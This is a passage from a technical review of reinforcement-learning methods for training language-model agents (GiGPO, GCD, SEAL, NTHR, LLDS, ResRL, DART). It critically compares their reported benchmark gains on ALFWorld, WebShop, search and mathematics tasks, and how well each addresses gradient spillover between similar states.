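| GRPO | 14.25 | 18.45 | 69.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% |
| GiGPO | 9.67 | 13.32 | 79.8% | 78.6% | 83.9% |
| RLVMR | 11.16 | 16.46 | 72.6% | 74.1% | 78.1% |

GCD lengthened training by 29% to 47%. If the training hours cover all 200 epochs, 150 epochs with GCD take roughly as long as 200 without it, and at equal time GCD's gains shrink to +2.8, −1.2 and +1.5 points. This comparison would understate GCD's benefit if ordinary training had already levelled off, as Liu and colleagues report, because extra hours would not have improved it. But the GCD runs gained 4 to 9 points in their last 50 epochs, which is odd for training that has nearly converged. Either GCD's improvement comes late in training or the scores fluctuate considerably between checkpoints.

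### Separation or extra knowledge

GCD gives the agent information that plain GRPO lacks. It labels individual steps, and some of the labels come from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote 100 critiques for the supervised training, and critiques in this format name a better action whenever they reject one. An agent that learns from such critiques that it should cool an apple in the fridge would do better in cooling tasks whether or not its hidden states changed. The suggestions can contain the same knowledge, since they summarize advice that the agent learned to write partly from those critiques.

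GiGPO, which inspired the labelling rule, also recognises repeated observations, but it uses them to assign credit for actions and has no judging task. On L2, GiGPO alone averages 65.1% over both models and both environments, and GRPO with GCD averages 65.9%. For the 1.5B model, GiGPO took about half as many hours. Much of GCD's benefit over plain GRPO may therefore come from knowing which steps were wasted, which doesn't require the agent to learn to classify anything. GCD also improves on GiGPO, so something else must contribute, possibly DeepSeek-V3's judgements.

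For the same reason, a drop in repeated actions under GCD would be weak evidence of separation. The labels directly teach the model that an action is bad if it leads back to an earlier observation.

The agents also did not become good judges of actions. In ALFWorld, their judgements were only 59% to 69% accurate, when guessing would give 50% on balanced labels. Errors in the labels may explain some of the shortfall, but if training had clearly separated good actions from bad ones, one would expect the model to tell them apart more accurately when asked directly.

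Liu and colleagues measured a change in the coupling. Using the output-layer formula, they computed the average influence between samples of the same class and between samples of different classes, and found a much larger gap between the two averages with GCD than with plain GRPO or GiGPO. This is the most direct evidence for separation, but the gap can widen even when harmful coupling increases. If the influence within a class rose from 0.9 to 1.5 and the influence between classes rose from 0.8 to 1.2, the gap would triple. The formula also covers only the last layer. It would be more informative to compare the full kernel before and after GCD for the same action in states where it is right and states where it is wrong.

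### Gains from other auxiliary losses

Auxiliary losses unrelated to the quality of actions can also help. In *EnvRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues trained agents to predict the next observation from an action, and to infer the action from the observations before and after it. With GRPO, this raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 72.8% to 77.4% for the 1.5B model and from 77.6% to 80.4% for the 7B model. The smaller model's success rate rose from 59.7% to 76.8% on cooling tasks, but only from 78.2% to 82.0% on heating tasks. Predicting what a microwave or a fridge does to an apple could help an agent distinguish heating tasks from cooling tasks, so these losses, which need no labels of action quality, might also reduce coupling.

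Even the content of such a loss may matter little. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld with a loss for predicting features of the next observation, such as the agent's location. Wang then replaced the targets with placebos (shuffled real targets, random words or random tokens). With one random seed, the agent reached 68.6% with the real targets and an average of 78.8% with the placebos. With another, it reached 57.9% with the real targets and 67.9% with the one placebo tested. A control with the same amount of computation but no targets reached 48.6%, no better than ordinary training. Wang concludes that the extra update acts as a regulariser and that the agent gained nothing from learning about its environment.

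The size of the placebos' lead is uncertain with so few seeds, but the experiment shows why GCD should also be tested against a placebo. Liu and colleagues have no control that gives the model an equally demanding extra task without separating good actions from bad ones. Such a control could have the model judge whether a response mentions a container, with a similar balance of labels and the same rewards. Wang's result does not directly apply to GCD, because GCD trains its judgements by reinforcement learning and Wang used a supervised loss.

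### SEAL

Li, Im and Li use a supervised loss, SEAL (Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning), to separate good and bad trajectories. They aim to prevent the entropy eruptions they attribute to similarity between successes and failures.

They attach a small classifier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), to the hidden state $h_{i,t}$ of every token $t$ that the model writes in attempt $i$. It estimates the probability that the token belongs to a successful attempt, $p_{i,t} = \sigma(\text{MLP}(h_{i,t}))$, where $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. The label $z_i$ is 1 for every token of a successful attempt and 0 for every token of a failed one. If attempt $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, the loss is

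$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAL}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i} \sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \big[\, z_i \log p_{i,t} + (1 - z_i) \log (1 - p_{i,t}) \,\big]$$

and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAL}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra loss. The trained agent acts without the classifier, so SEAL costs nothing at test time.

The gradient of this loss moves each hidden state in proportion to $z_i - p_{i,t}$. Hidden states from successes move in the direction that raises the classifier's output, and those from failures move in the opposite direction. The updates shrink as the classifier's output approaches the correct label, which can happen while hidden states from successes and failures still have a large inner product.

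SEAL's labels have the same weakness as outcome rewards, since they mark a correct search in a failed attempt as wrong and a wasted step in a successful attempt as correct. When successful and failed attempts pass through the same hidden state, the classifier minimizes its loss by predicting the fraction of those attempts that succeed. In the appliance example, that fraction is 0.4 in the heating state, where the agent chooses "microwave" 40% of the time, and 0.3 in the cooling state, where it chooses "fridge" 30% of the time. These targets are so close that the loss does little to separate the two states, even though rewarding "microwave" in the heating state strongly raises its probability in the cooling state. Once the agent succeeds at both tasks, both targets are close to 1 and the loss no longer separates the states. SEAL should help more when the agent reasons before choosing the wrong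 appliance, because the hidden states during that faulty reasoning lead mostly to failure.

Li, Im and Li tested SEAL with four models, two benchmarks, and both GRPO and GiGPO. SEAL raised the average success rate in all sixteen comparisons. With GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.81 points in ALFWorld and 3.13 in WebShop. The ALFWorld figure weights the six task types equally, and most of the gain came from examining objects under a lamp, where success rose from 71.4% to 85.7%, equivalent to going from 10 to 12 successes in 14 attempts.

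The largest improvement was in WebShop, where Llama3.2-1B collapsed to 0% with GRPO but reached 79.69% with SEAL. GiGPO without SEAL also avoided the collapse and reached 75%. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how often SEAL prevents a collapse.

For two of the models, Li, Im and Li repeated the GRPO experiments with three seeds. All four gains were smaller than in the main results:

| Model | Benchmark | Gain in the main results | GRPO, three runs | GRPO with SEAL, three runs | Gain over three runs |
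|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | ALFWorld | +4.68 | 91.29 ± 2.35 | 94.23 ± 2.57 | +2.94 |
| Llama3.2-3B | WebShop | +14.45 | 67.11 ± 4.11 | 76.95 ± 3.12 | +9.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | +2.81 | 82.20 ± 2.57 | 83.40 ± 2.76 | +1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | +3.13 | 76.95 ± 1.81 | 77.73 ± 1.17 | +0.78 |

If the ranges are standard deviations, the Llama model's gain on WebShop is about three times its standard error, while the Qwen model's gains are smaller than their standard errors. SEAL seems to help most where ordinary training is unstable, as one would expect from a method designed to prevent eruptions.

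Other measurements also suggest more stable training. Entropy fluctuated less with SEAL, and agents in WebShop repeated fewer of their own sentences. GPT-4 rated their outputs as less repetitive and less incoherent. In WebShop, intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked best, but most values gave better results than training without SEAL.

When agents learned to answer questions with a search engine, SEAL raised the average score from 44.4% to 48.4% for Llama3.2-3B and from 45.2% to 46.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. As with GCD, the gains were larger on question sets from outside the training data. Llama3.2-3B gained an average of 4.5 points on those sets and 2.8 on the two it had trained on, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.1 and 0.2.

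Li, Im and Li do not report whether SEAL moved the hidden states of successes and failures apart or changed the kernel between them. Their evidence for the mechanism is that training became steadier, which many kinds of regularisation could also cause.

### GCD and SEAL compared

The two methods share an idea but differ in most details:

| | GCD | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| What the model classifies | One action, after reading it under a judging prompt | Every token, as it writes |
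| Source of the labels | Repeated observations, final steps and DeepSeek-V3 | Whether the attempt succeeded |
| Training signal | GRPO rewards for correct verdicts | Supervised loss on a separate classifier |
| Main problem it targets | Flawed actions on unfamiliar tasks | Surges of entropy |
| Repeated runs | None reported | Three seeds for two of four models, with GRPO |

GCD's labels are better suited to removing a particular flawed action, because they can mark a wasted step in an attempt that succeeds. SEAL works directly on the hidden states the agent uses when it acts, and it needs no stronger model, so its gains cannot come from DeepSeek-V3's knowledge. The two methods' success rates are not comparable, because Liu and colleagues use a cold start and different test tasks. Li, Im and Li also train on all six types of ALFWorld task, so they have no equivalent of the L2 test.

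The findings on value heads conflict. SEAL's classifier is effectively a value head, because it learns to predict success from the hidden state, but Liu and colleagues found that such an output made the agent slightly worse. They tested it in supervised training with labels for single actions, while Li, Im and Li use it during reinforcement learning with an adjustable weight. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, as could noise, since the effect was only two points.

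SEAL would be the easier method to test with a placebo. One could shuffle the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the attempts and leave the rest of training unchanged. The shuffled labels would still add a gradient, but it would not systematically separate successes from failures. If agents trained this way were as stable and successful as agents trained with the real labels, that separation could not be what makes SEAL work.

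## Changing rewards, token weights and starting points

In the spillover sum, each sample contributes its advantage times its kernel with the affected sample. Methods that separate hidden states try to shrink the kernel. Other remedies leave the model's representations alone and change another part of the sum. Step-level rewards change the advantages, and a cold start changes the probabilities reinforcement learning starts from. NTHR and ResRL reduce the penalty on selected tokens, and LLDS adds terms to the sum. DART instead gives reasoning and tool use separate parameters, which sets the kernel between them to zero.

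### Comparing actions taken in the same state

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, added a comparison between individual steps and called the result GiGPO. All attempts at a task start in the same state and often pass through the same states later. GiGPO finds the states that recur and groups the actions that the agent took in each. It scores each action by its discounted return,

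$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1, so a success that comes sooner counts for more. The advantage of a step is then

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

Here $A^E$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, $A^S$ compares the action's return with the average return in the same state, and $\omega$ is a weight that Feng and colleagues set to 1.

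Suppose an agent opens an empty drawer, is back in the same state two steps later, and then goes to the fridge, which leads to success after ten more steps. With $\gamma = 0.95$, going to the fridge has a return of 0.60 and opening the drawer has a return of 0.54. If the group contains no other actions from that state, dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into step advantages of +1 and −1. In a group with two successes out of eight, the episode advantage $A^E$ is +1.73. The total is then +2.73 for going to the fridge and +0.73 for opening the drawer, so GiGPO still rewards the wasted step, but much less than the useful one.

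In the model with a constant push, a wasted step that adds a 2% risk of failure has a takeover threshold of 0.005, so a push of 0.01 is enough for it to take over. Without division by the standard deviation, discounting adds about 0.06 to the penalty for the wasted step, which raises the threshold to 0.02. Discounting also increases the push, because the good action behind it gets a step advantage too. If that action raises the success rate by 0.4 with ten steps to go, its total value rises from 0.4 to about 0.64, and the push rises from 0.01 to 0.016. This is still below the new threshold, so the wasted step settles at a probability of about 0.28 if it starts below 0.72.

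Liu and colleagues raise the same problem in general terms. A step-level reward increases the penalty on a flawed action, but it may also increase the advantage of the good action that makes the flawed one more likely. If both grow by the same factor, the balance points do not change. Step-level rewards should therefore help most against flaws that outcome rewards hardly penalise.

Feng and colleagues trained each agent with three random seeds. In ALFWorld, GiGPO raised the success rate from 72.8% to 86.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 77.6% to 90.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. In WebShop, the two models gained 8.2 and 6.7 points. The ALFWorld gains are more than twice the largest standard deviation in either comparison, so they are better established than most results on coupling. The extra computation takes about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

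The sizes of the state groups also give some evidence about repetition. Each task gets eight attempts, so a group of ten or more actions means at least one attempt returned to the same state. Such groups fell from about 22% of the total early in training to about 15% by iteration 75, and by iteration 140 most groups contained six to eight actions. Feng and colleagues do not report the same figures for GRPO, so the decline may not be specific to GiGPO.

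GiGPO needs states that match exactly, so when no state recurs, $A^S$ is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. It also compares actions only within one task, so it never compares "microwave" in a heating task with "microwave" in a cooling task. In 2026, Lei and colleagues used GiGPO to check that their own method still helps when the optimiser already assigns credit to individual steps.

### Rewarding kinds of reasoning

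Zhang and colleagues' RLVMR rewards the agent for planning, exploring and reflecting, in addition to the outcome. This too changes the advantages of individual steps, but it rewards habits of reasoning, and coupling could help here. "Go to the microwave" is right in some states and wrong in very similar ones, whereas checking whether the last command worked is sensible almost everywhere, so rewarding that check does little harm when the effect spreads to similar states.

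Liu and colleagues compared several algorithms after the same cold start. These are averages over two model sizes and both environments:

| Algorithm | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.7% | 71.7% | 58.4% |
| PPO | 77.8% | 72.8% | 60.2% |
| RLVMR | 79.3% | 74.9% | 60.7% |
| GiGPO | 81.0% | 75.4% | 65.1% |

GiGPO gained 3.3 points over GRPO on L0 and 6.6 on L2, eliminating about 15% of GRPO's failures at each level. GiGPO is not designed to separate hidden states, so a large gain on unseen types of task is not a reliable sign that a method has reduced coupling. Coupling may even have caused the gain, because penalizing wasted steps more strongly in familiar tasks can also make them rarer in unfamiliar ones.

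### Starting with fewer flaws

A cold start changes the probabilities in the sum but not its form. Liu and colleagues recommend it because it should keep the probabilities of flawed actions well below 0.5, in the safe regime.

In the model with balance points at 0.2 and 0.8, lowering a flaw's starting point has a lasting effect only if the flaw would otherwise have started above 0.8. Even a flaw that starts at 0.05 climbs to 0.2, because the push exceeds the penalty anywhere below 0.2.

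The benefit is larger if the push shrinks as the good action's probability approaches 1. Suppose $\xi\delta = 0.8$ and the flawed action starts with probability 0.1. If the good action starts at 0.5, the push is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 against a penalty of 0.09, so the flawed action becomes more likely. If supervised training has already raised the good action to 0.9, the push is only 0.072, and the flawed action becomes less likely from the start. On this account, demonstrations help by teaching the good action as well as by removing the bad one, because later updates then reinforce the bad one less.

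On L2 tasks in ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 27.0% of the time untrained, 48.4% after GRPO alone, and 85.1% after a cold start and GRPO. In ScienceWorld, the cold start raised the success rate after GRPO from 26.6% to 41.4%. These gains are weak evidence about coupling, because demonstrations also teach the agent how the environment works and how to plan sensibly. A cold start can still cause spillover. Demonstrations of heating without any of cooling would make "microwave" more likely in cooling tasks, with no penalty to oppose the increase.

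Liu and colleagues also tried adding other data to the supervised stage. They gave a 3B Qwen2.5 model 1,000 training samples, and in some runs added 100 samples in which the model predicts what an action will lead to, or 100 in which it judges an action. All runs then used GRPO, and the last also used GCD, the judging task described earlier:

| Training | ALFWorld L0 | ALFWorld L2 | ScienceWorld L0 | ScienceWorld L2 |
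|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 88.3% | 50.4% | 53.1% | 28.4% |
| With predictions | 88.7% | 53.8% | 55.3% | 31.7% |
| With judgements | 89.2% | 56.7% | 53.8% | 33.3% |
| With judgements, then GCD | 91.2% | 63.5% | 55.3% | 37.9% |

Judgement data added 6.3 and 4.9 points on L2. Prediction data, which does not label actions as good or bad, added 3.4 and 3.3 points. More than half of the benefit may therefore come from any extra training in reasoning about actions and their consequences. The remaining differences of 2.9 and 1.6 points are small enough to be due to chance.

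### Sparing tokens that correct responses share

The other methods mostly address penalties that lower the probability of good samples. Deng and colleagues, who found lazy likelihood displacement in mathematics training, proposed a remedy in the same paper, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. Their negative token hidden reward (NTHR) works on one group of responses at a time:

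1. For each token in an incorrect response, add up its output-layer kernel with every token of every correct response. A high total means that penalising this token lowers the probability of the correct responses.
2. Compute the same total for the tokens of each correct response, and average it over that response. The lowest of these averages, times a constant, is the threshold.
3. Multiply the advantage of every token above the threshold by a factor below 1, so that its penalty shrinks.

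This shrinks the negative terms in the sum that have the largest positive kernels with correct responses. Deng and colleagues tested it with single updates, setting the penalty on the selected tokens to zero. The likelihood of correct responses rose more than under GRPO for every question, while removing the penalty from an equal number of random tokens helped only modestly.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 33.88% over five mathematics tests when trained with GRPO and 36.30% with NTHR, the largest gain of the five comparisons in the paper. But the improvement came almost entirely from two small tests. The score rose from 35.0% to 47.5% on AMC, which is five more of its 40 problems, and from 6.7% to 10.0% on AIME 2024, which is one more of its 30. The NTHR model solved five fewer problems on MATH500 and scored 3.1 points lower on Olympiad, a much larger set, so it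 solved fewer problems in total than the GRPO model.

The other comparisons follow a similar pattern. Across all five, NTHR gained an average of 4.5 points on AMC and 3.4 on AIME, but averaged 0.1 points lower on the three larger tests. NTHR changes the likelihood of correct responses, but these results do not show that it makes the model better at mathematics.

### NTHR in agent tasks

Liu and colleagues tried NTHR on Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld:

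| Method | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 92.9% | 87.5% | 48.1% |
| NTHR | 89.4% | 85.7% | 49.5% |

They conclude that the method does not suit agents. They argue that in mathematics, correct and incorrect responses mostly share words that link one step of logic to the next, and training can exempt these words from the penalty without much loss. In agent tasks, the shared tokens belong to the actions and the planning behind them, so exempting them almost removes the penalty.

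Repeated actions illustrate the argument. "Open drawer 3" is useful the first time and wasted the second, though the two prompts are nearly the same. If successful attempts open the drawer once and failed ones keep opening it, the repeated command has a large kernel value with the useful first one. NTHR would then reduce the penalty on tokens that should be penalized.

This problem is general because the kernel is symmetric. The tokens whose penalties most harm correct responses are also the ones that become most likely when correct responses are rewarded. NTHR weakens the penalties on these tokens, which protects good actions but also lets similar flawed ones become more likely.

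The scores support this only weakly. The differences of 3.5 and 1.8 points are smaller than the variation between runs of this size in other ALFWorld studies. On L2, where spillover matters most, NTHR also did slightly better than GRPO.

### Resisting falls in likelihood

LLDS, from *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, leaves GRPO's penalties in place and counteracts their side effects. It considers only attempts whose advantage is zero or positive. Training has no reason to make these less likely, so a fall in their probability is unintended. For each token, let

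$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\text{old}} - \log \pi_\theta$$

be the drop in log-probability since the agent produced the attempt. LLDS first adds up $\Delta$ over all the tokens of an action, meaning everything the agent writes between two tool results. If the total is positive, the action has become less likely, and the loss includes $\max(0, \Delta)$ for each of its tokens. If the action as a whole has become more likely, the loss ignores it, even if some of its tokens have lost probability. Training minimises

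$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{LLDS}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. In the spillover sum, this works much like a small extra advantage on good tokens that have lost probability. It has no effect until the policy has moved away from the one that produced the samples.

The strength matters. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a 3B model collapsed at about step 220 instead of step 200, whereas with 0.2 training remained stable. The study reports these average scores on seven sets of factual questions:

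| Model | GRPO | With LLDS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 31.2% | 36.0% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 35.0% | 48.0% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% | 22% |

The paper's headline gain for the 3B model, 45.2%, is for a variant that protects the final answer less, to encourage the base model to search more than once. That variant scored 44.0%, which is 41% above GRPO's 31.2%, so the 45.2% figure appears to be a mistake.

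The GRPO scores come from an earlier study's best checkpoints before collapse. This favors GRPO in one respect, since its final models were useless. It also means the gain includes both the improvement from LLDS within a given number of steps and the improvement from being able to train for longer. Longer training may matter more for an agent that would otherwise collapse.

LLDS could be less helpful against repeated or wasted steps. If an agent succeeds despite examining the fridge unnecessarily, the wasted action belongs to an attempt with a positive advantage, so LLDS protects it too. LLDS then counteracts penalties from failed attempts that would make the action rarer. The study tested only search tasks, where the main danger was losing good actions.

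### Scaling penalties by geometry

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, use hidden states to decide how strongly to penalise each token. For each prompt, they collect hidden states from the tokens of successful responses and subtract the average. They then find the 64 directions in which these states vary most. These directions span the positive subspace, and $P$ denotes the projection onto it. A token in a failed response, with hidden state $x$ after the same subtraction, has the residual

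$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert (I - P)\,x \rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The residual measures how much of the hidden state lies outside the positive subspace. ResRL rescales it to a number $z$ between 0 and 1 within the group and multiplies the token's negative advantage by

$$\omega = \xi + (1-\xi)\,z$$

so that $\xi$ is the smallest weight a penalty can have. A token whose hidden state resembles those in successful responses gets a light penalty, and an unusual one gets the full penalty.

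ResRL relies on a proof that a larger residual lowers an upper bound on the inner product between the failed token's hidden state and those of successful tokens. The bound leaves out the other factor in the output-layer kernel, the product of the prediction errors, which determines the kernel's sign. In the heating task, "microwave" and "fridge" come from the same hidden state, but their kernel is negative, so penalising "fridge" helps "microwave". ResRL would give this penalty a low weight because the hidden state lies close to the positive subspace. NTHR includes the prediction errors, so it would not reduce the penalty.

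ResRL also multiplies every positive advantage by 0.1. It takes this from negative sample reinforcement (NSR), an earlier method that relies mainly on penalties. The comparison with NSR is therefore a better test of the projection than the comparison with GRPO. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the scores were:

| Model | GRPO | NSR | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
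| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

The projection adds 1.1 to 4.9 points to NSR. For the smallest and largest models, most of the gain over GRPO comes from NSR's lighter rewards.

In agent tasks, ResRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 74.8% to 86.7% in ALFWorld and from 65.6% to 71.5% in WebShop, averaged over three seeds. There is no NSR result for these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the projection. Within ALFWorld, success at examining objects under a lamp rose from 43.7% to 85.5%, but success at cooling objects rose only from 77.7% to 78.7%.

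Smaller rewards reduce the spillover that strengthens flawed actions, but they also weaken the correction. In the appliance example, a heating task pushes "microwave" up in the cooling state by 0.194, and the cooling task's own updates push it down by 0.108. With rewards at a tenth of their size, the figures are 0.089 and 0.040. The correction shrinks proportionally more because much of it came from rewarding "fridge".

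### Leaving out near-identical pairs

A blunter option is to drop successes and failures that are almost identical to each other, as Razin and colleagues did with pairs of responses in DPO. Deng and colleagues decided against dropping incorrect responses that resemble correct ones, because it wastes data and doesn't help correct responses that become only slightly more likely.

Near-identical pairs may also be the most instructive. Suppose a success and a failure have gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, and advantages of 1 and −1. The shared part of the gradients cancels, leaving an update of length $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.45$ that reflects how the responses differ, such as the missing 29 in a list of primes. Leaving the pair out avoids some interference but also removes the comparison that isolates the mistake.

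### Separate parameters for reasoning and tool use

DART, the method of Li, Yi and colleagues, uses separate adapters. Special markers in the text, such as the one that opens a search query, determine which adapter is active. Each token uses and updates only the active adapter, so the kernel between a reasoning token and a query token is exactly zero.

To show that the two skills interfere, Li, Yi and colleagues compared models trained on reasoning tokens only, on query tokens only, and on both. They estimated each model's accuracy on a question from 50 answers and converted it to log-odds $z$. The interaction between the skills is then

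$$\lambda = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{reasoning}} - z_{\text{query}} + z_{\text{base}}$$

The interaction was negative for most questions, which the paper interprets as interference. But a negative value can also mean that two improvements overlap. If the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and each specialised model 60%, the formula predicts 90% from joint training. A joint model that reaches 80% has an interaction of −0.8, even though it does better than either specialised model.

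The comparison between adapters is stronger evidence. MixLoRA, which lets several adapters share each token's gradient, averaged 32.5% with the 3B base model, only slightly above ordinary joint training and well below DART's 40.5%. Given the same retrieved documents, DART also answered more questions correctly than the jointly trained agent, so the gain did not come only from better searches.

DART does not separate good actions from bad ones. It would use the same adapter for "Go to the microwave" in heating and cooling tasks, so the kernel between the two cases could be as large as before.

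### The methods side by side

| Method | What it changes | Spillover it targets | Tasks and model sizes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Advantages of single steps | Rewards that lift flawed actions, opposed by larger penalties | ALFWorld and WebShop, 1.5B and 7B | ALFWorld, 7B: 77.6% to 90.8% |
| RLVMR | Rewards for kinds of reasoning | The same | ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, 1.5B and 7B | Average L2 score: 58.4% to 60.7% |
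| Cold start | Initial probabilities | The same, by starting with fewer flaws | ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, 7B | ALFWorld L2: 48.4% to 85.1% |
| NTHR | Penalties on tokens shared with correct responses | Penalties that lower good samples | Mathematics, 0.5B to 3B; ALFWorld, 7B | Mathematics, 3B: 33.9% to 36.3%; ALFWorld L0: 92.9% to 89.4% |
| LLDS | An extra loss when good actions lose probability | Penalties that lower good samples | Search, 3B and 7B | 7B base model: 35.0% to 48.0% |
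| ResRL | Penalties, by distance from successful hidden states; all rewards cut to a tenth | Penalties that lower good samples | Mathematics, 1.7B to 8B; code, 4B; function calling, 8B; ALFWorld and WebShop, 7B | ALFWorld: 74.8% to 86.7% |
| DART | Parameters that reasoning and tool use share | Effects of each skill on the other | Search and database queries, 3B to 14B | Search, 3B base model: 30.3% to 40.5% |

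NTHR, LLDS and ResRL protect good samples from penalties but do little about rewards that make bad samples more likely. GiGPO, RLVMR and a cold start can keep flawed actions unlikely, either by counteracting the spillover from rewarded good actions or by leaving less flawed behavior for it to strengthen. None of the seven methods selectively weakens the rewards that cause this spillover.

A counterpart to NTHR could do that by shrinking the reward on a successful attempt's tokens when they have a large kernel with known flawed actions. It would be harder to build because NTHR uses correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt, whereas the flawed action may occur in a different task or one that training never includes. It would also slow the learning of the good action, since the tokens that raise the probability of "microwave" in cooling tasks are the ones that teach the agent to use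 it for heating.
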